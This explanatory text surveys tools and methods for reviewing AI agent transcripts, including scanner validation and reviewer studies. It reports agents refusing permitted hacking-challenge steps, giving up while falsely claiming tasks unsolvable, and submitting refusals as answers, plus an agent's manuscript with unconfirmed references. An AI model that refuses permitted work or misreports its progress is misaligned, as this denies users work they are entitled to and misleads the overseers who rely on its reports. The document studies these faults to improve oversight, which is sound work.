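| 4. Refine the question | Choose signs that a scanner could detect | Notes from the sample |
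| 5. Build a scanner | Write instructions and try them on a few runs | The scanner's mistakes |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with human labels | Transcripts it flagged and ones it didn't |
| 7. Use the results | Fix the test, rerun tasks or analyse the labels | The passages behind surprising results |

In an example that Dubois and colleagues work through, models did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. When the researchers read some low-scoring runs, they found that the models had refused key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the scores partly reflected unwillingness rather than inability. The researchers then searched every transcript for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways.

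The researchers replaced the word search with a language model that sorted each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes tried to continue the hacking task instead of grading it. After they corrected its instructions, its labels matched human labels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998 for whether a refusal had occurred and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories.

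That result is weaker than it looks. One researcher supplied the human labels, and the guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner. While checking the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and claimed a challenge was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include these runs, then compared the scanner with the same validation set again. They would have needed new transcripts to test the revised definition properly. Some benchmark tasks are also broken, and the new definition could hide them because an agent that correctly reports one would count as refusing.

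For the sampled reading in step 3, Dubois and colleagues suggest including successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and tasks on which results varied between attempts. To cover more transcripts, reviewers can read just the start and end of some. Rare but serious cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, are worth oversampling. A sample chosen this way helps reviewers find problems but can't show how common they are. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of this advice comes from informal experience, and that nobody yet knows how large a validation set should be.

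### Searching and labelling many transcripts

Docent, a tool from Transluce, lets reviewers explore a collection of transcripts with the help of a language model. It suits a reviewer who doesn't yet know what to look for. Inspect Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs and the AI Security Institute, is better for applying the same check to every run. The user writes a scanner to label the runs, and can see each label with an explanation and references to the messages it is based on. Inspect Scout can also compare these labels with human ones.

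Mohl and colleagues describe several faults that people found by using these methods. Docent's developers discovered unsolvable problems in benchmarks. Another team used Docent on 21,730 agent runs and found a bug that had leaked data to an agent on τ-Bench. Researchers at the AI Security Institute ran an automated analysis of 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had submitted a refusal as its answer on roughly 30% of its tasks.

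People using these tools found faults that a pass rate wouldn't have revealed. But these findings don't show how many faults they would have found by reading without the tools, or how many they missed.

### Following one long run

Transect (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) is built on Inspect Scout and turns a long run into a timeline that reviewers can explore. The timeline separates two kinds of information. Some comes directly from the records, such as how much text the agent produced and when a person sent it a message. The rest consists of labels from a language model, such as "debugging" or "writing up". Reviewers can click any label to read the part of the transcript it describes.

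Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on one run from the study in which agents attempted research questions from unpublished papers. The main agent handed much of the work to 79 helper agents, and together they generated about 13 million tokens. A language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with one research activity. It labelled only two as forming hypotheses, compared with 56 as reflecting on progress. The agents used about three quarters of their tokens writing and reviewing the manuscript.

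The agent may have spent far too little time on ideas, or the scanner may have missed ideas that came up while the agent was mostly doing something else, because it gave each output only one main label. The timeline makes it easier to notice the apparent gap and find the relevant passages, but a reviewer still has to read them to choose between these explanations.

Transect also shows where the labels are unreliable. The language model labelled every output five times, which gives ten pairs of answers per output. A grey strip shows the share of those pairs that differ. If four answers are "debugging" and one is "reflecting", four of the ten pairs differ and the strip shows 0.4. All five answers matched for about 82% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues stress that matching answers can still be wrong, since the model can make the same mistake five times.

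Some of the most useful findings didn't depend on labels. Software compared the paper's 46 references with public databases and couldn't confirm 18 of them. It couldn't confirm 4 of the 69 references in the human-written paper on the same question. Unconfirmed references aren't necessarily invented, but they give the reviewer a short list to check.

If an agent made several attempts at a task, Transect by default selects the earliest one recorded as successful, so a safety board interested in failures would need to change that setting. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a single run and don't compare reviewers who use it with reviewers who don't.

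### Breaking outputs into fragments

Kim and colleagues did run such a comparison for Evalet, which breaks each output into fragments and labels what each one does. In one example, a model explains immune cells to a young child by describing them "shooting their special microscopic guns". Evalet labels this as personification, which helps keep the child's attention, and as war imagery, which may not suit a young child. It also groups similar fragments from different outputs on a map, so a user can see whether the model often relies on war imagery and whether the LLM judge treats it consistently.

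Ten people with experience of language-model projects tried two versions of the tool, one with the fragment labels and one that gave each output an overall score and a written explanation. With each version, participants had 15 minutes to review 100 short horror stories or advertisements. They listed problems in the outputs, as well as evaluations they thought were wrong or inconsistent.

| Average per participant | Fragment labels | Overall scores |
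|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the LLM judge's evaluations | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Problems found in the outputs | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to fix the output problems (out of 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Times they opened an output in detail | 21 | 34 |

Participants found about 48% more problems with the LLM judge's evaluations when they had fragment labels (p = 0.04), which is some evidence that the labels helped them check the judge. But Kim and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so they counted disagreements rather than confirmed errors. Evalet also shows several ratings for each output instead of one, which gives people more to disagree with.

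Participants found slightly fewer problems in the outputs themselves, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They were much more confident that they could fix the problems they found, but nobody tested whether they could. In a separate exercise, participants tried to correct the judge's evaluations. With fragment labels, they did slightly better on the advertisements (77% of test cases against 73%) but worse on the horror stories (25% against 38%). Each figure comes from only five people.

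Some participants also said they lost sight of the "bigger picture" when working with fragments. That would be a serious weakness when reviewing agents, because their worst failures may depend on how dozens of harmless-looking steps fit together.

### Seeing many outputs at once

Reviewers may also misjudge a model because they have seen only one of its possible answers. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GROVE, a tool that merges many answers to the same prompt into a graph. Words that several answers share become a single point, and the paths split where the answers differ. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to invent historical figures, the graph made it obvious that most had the first name Elara.

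Three studies with people recruited online compared the graph with a plain list of the same answers. The participants acted as game designers reviewing descriptions of monsters and places.

| Task | People in both conditions | Accuracy with the graph compared with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 36 | 12 points higher |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 answers | 26 | 6 points lower |
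| Find differences between two sets of 20 answers | 40 | 10 points lower |

All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Reif and colleagues could mark the participants' answers as right or wrong. On the variety task, they counted the set generated with a higher randomness setting as the more varied one, which is reasonable but not always true. In the first two studies, they excluded people who ran out of time on one version, including 18 of the 44 who started the second study.

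In all three studies, participants thought the graph was better for understanding the range of outputs. They were right, but in two of the studies they answered specific questions less accurately with the graph. A company that chose its review tool by asking users which one helped them understand more could therefore choose one that leads to more mistakes.

Reif and colleagues recommend using the graph and the list together, the graph to look for overall patterns and the list to check details. Most participants liked this idea, but the studies didn't measure how accurate people would be using both. The answers in the studies were also short and similar in structure, but two agents may solve the same problem in completely different ways, which would leave little for a graph to merge.

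### Adding missing information to scores

These tools all need transcripts or outputs, so someone who has only a table of scores can't use them. Evaluation Cards instead show what is missing from the public record of a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied them to about 100,000 published results from 5,816 models.

| Signal | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Are the settings needed to repeat the test public? | At least one was missing for 96.5% of results |
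| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation exists? | 10.7% for the median benchmark |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Only one party had reported 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Do different organisations get similar scores? | Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups |

Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language summary. If the prompt settings are missing, readers see them listed as missing in the technical view, or read in the summary that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. This could help readers who, like many users of the EU dashboard, aren't sure what a score leaves out.

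The cards are better for spotting missing information than for judging the information that exists. The completeness signal measures whether the documentation covers certain topics, so a badly designed benchmark could score well if its developers described it fully. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks, but completeness is still a number, and a buyer could set a threshold for it.

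They developed the cards using interviews with evaluators and policy staff, who generally liked them, but they haven't yet tested whether the cards help readers make better decisions. Palani and Setlur (2026) leave the same gap in *Lexara*, where six developers used a tool for evaluating chatbots that analyse data. After two weeks, the developers reported that it helped them choose models and prompts, but their opinions don't show how many faults they found or missed.

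### Can labels become another scorecard?

A safety board could easily treat the output of these tools as a set of scores. "Two of 580 outputs formed hypotheses" summarises the outputs using a fixed set of categories, and it loses context much as a pass rate does. The categories may also fit poorly. When Kim and colleagues tested Evalet's method on a question about how to pop a balloon, it marked several harmless sentences as harmful.

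Even a scanner that is almost always right can give a misleading count of something rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious fault. The scanner finds 8 of them but also flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 transcripts. It labels nearly 98% of the transcripts correctly, yet it reports 28 faults, almost three times the true number.

The Evalet study gives some reason to worry about how people use such labels. Seven of the ten participants used the scores to decide which outputs to open, and they often chose those with scores of 0% or 100%. One said they moved on if an output had scored 100% and its summary seemed sensible. Fragment labels also led people to open fewer outputs to read in detail, although the tool is partly meant to reduce reading.

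Labels may also affect what reviewers look for. Reviewers normally revise their criteria as they grade outputs, but an Evalet participant said "it seems like this is already doing all of that for us". This saves effort, but a reviewer who adopts the model's categories (its frame, in Klein's terms) without questioning them may never notice a problem that fits none of them.

However, detailed labels can also make readers more critical. People with fragment labels challenged the LLM judge more often than people with overall scores. But the researchers had told them to look for mistakes, and a board member who opens a dashboard ten minutes before a meeting may not have that instruction or the time to follow it.

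### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

**Links to the source text** let a reader check a label without searching for the passage. They can also improve the labels. Dubois and colleagues advise making scanners cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. The Evalet study doesn't show how much links help on their own, since both versions it compared highlighted the relevant passages. The benefit it found must have come from something else, such as the separate labels and short explanations. Links lead only to text the scanner flagged, so they don't help a reader find what it missed.

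**Random samples of unflagged cases** can do that. If a scanner has missed M faulty transcripts among U unflagged ones, and a person reads n of those at random, the chance of finding none of the missed cases is approximately:

(1 − n/U)ᴹ

In the example above, the scanner left 972 transcripts unflagged, two of them faulty. A person who read 100 of these at random would have about an 80% chance of finding neither. Finding no faults in that sample would rule out 28 or more missed cases with 95% confidence, but it wouldn't rule out 10. Ruling out 10 would take about 250 transcripts, and more if the reader sometimes overlooks a fault. The statistics behind this safeguard are well established, but researchers haven't measured whether organisations keep paying people to read hundreds of transcripts that seem to have nothing wrong.

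**Visible uncertainty** could show readers which labels to check. Besides the grey strips, Transect displays a warning when repeated labels agree too little or more than 95% of the time. Very high agreement can mean that a model is reacting to the name of a category instead of the behaviour. Users can test for this by replacing the names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. Transect can also have a second model review doubtful labels, but that model sees the original label, so its agreement isn't independent evidence.

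Researchers haven't tested whether these warnings make reviewers more accurate. The nearest evidence is a study by Swoopes and co-authors, which Reif and colleagues cite. It found that people who saw only one answer from a language model trusted it too much, and that seeing several helped them understand that its answers vary. This finding supports showing variation in what a model writes, but reviewers may react differently to disagreement about a label.

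**Recording a judgement before seeing the summary** should reduce anchoring. Dubois and colleagues make a similar recommendation for validation, that people label transcripts without seeing the scanner's answers. The engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro worked in this order and found more broken tasks than the agent-assisted review did. But the two reviews also differed in other ways, so the audit can't show how much the order mattered.

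Nobody can read 13 million tokens before looking at a summary, so a more practical rule would be for reviewers to read a few randomly chosen stretches of the run without labels, write down what they think is happening, and then see the labels for those stretches. Disagreements could reveal a mistake by the reviewer or the scanner, or a category that doesn't fit.

Researchers could test this with planted faults. Mohl and colleagues made some by altering tasks and prompts, because ordinary transcripts contained too few clear faults for developing their scanners. Researchers could give reviewers transcripts with planted faults and a summary that mentions only half of them, and randomly assign each reviewer to read the summary before or after judging the transcripts. They would then count the faults each group found and ask how confident its members were that they had found them all. If people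 who read the summary first found more of the faults it mentioned but fewer of those it left out, an organisation could weigh the time saved against the faults it would miss.
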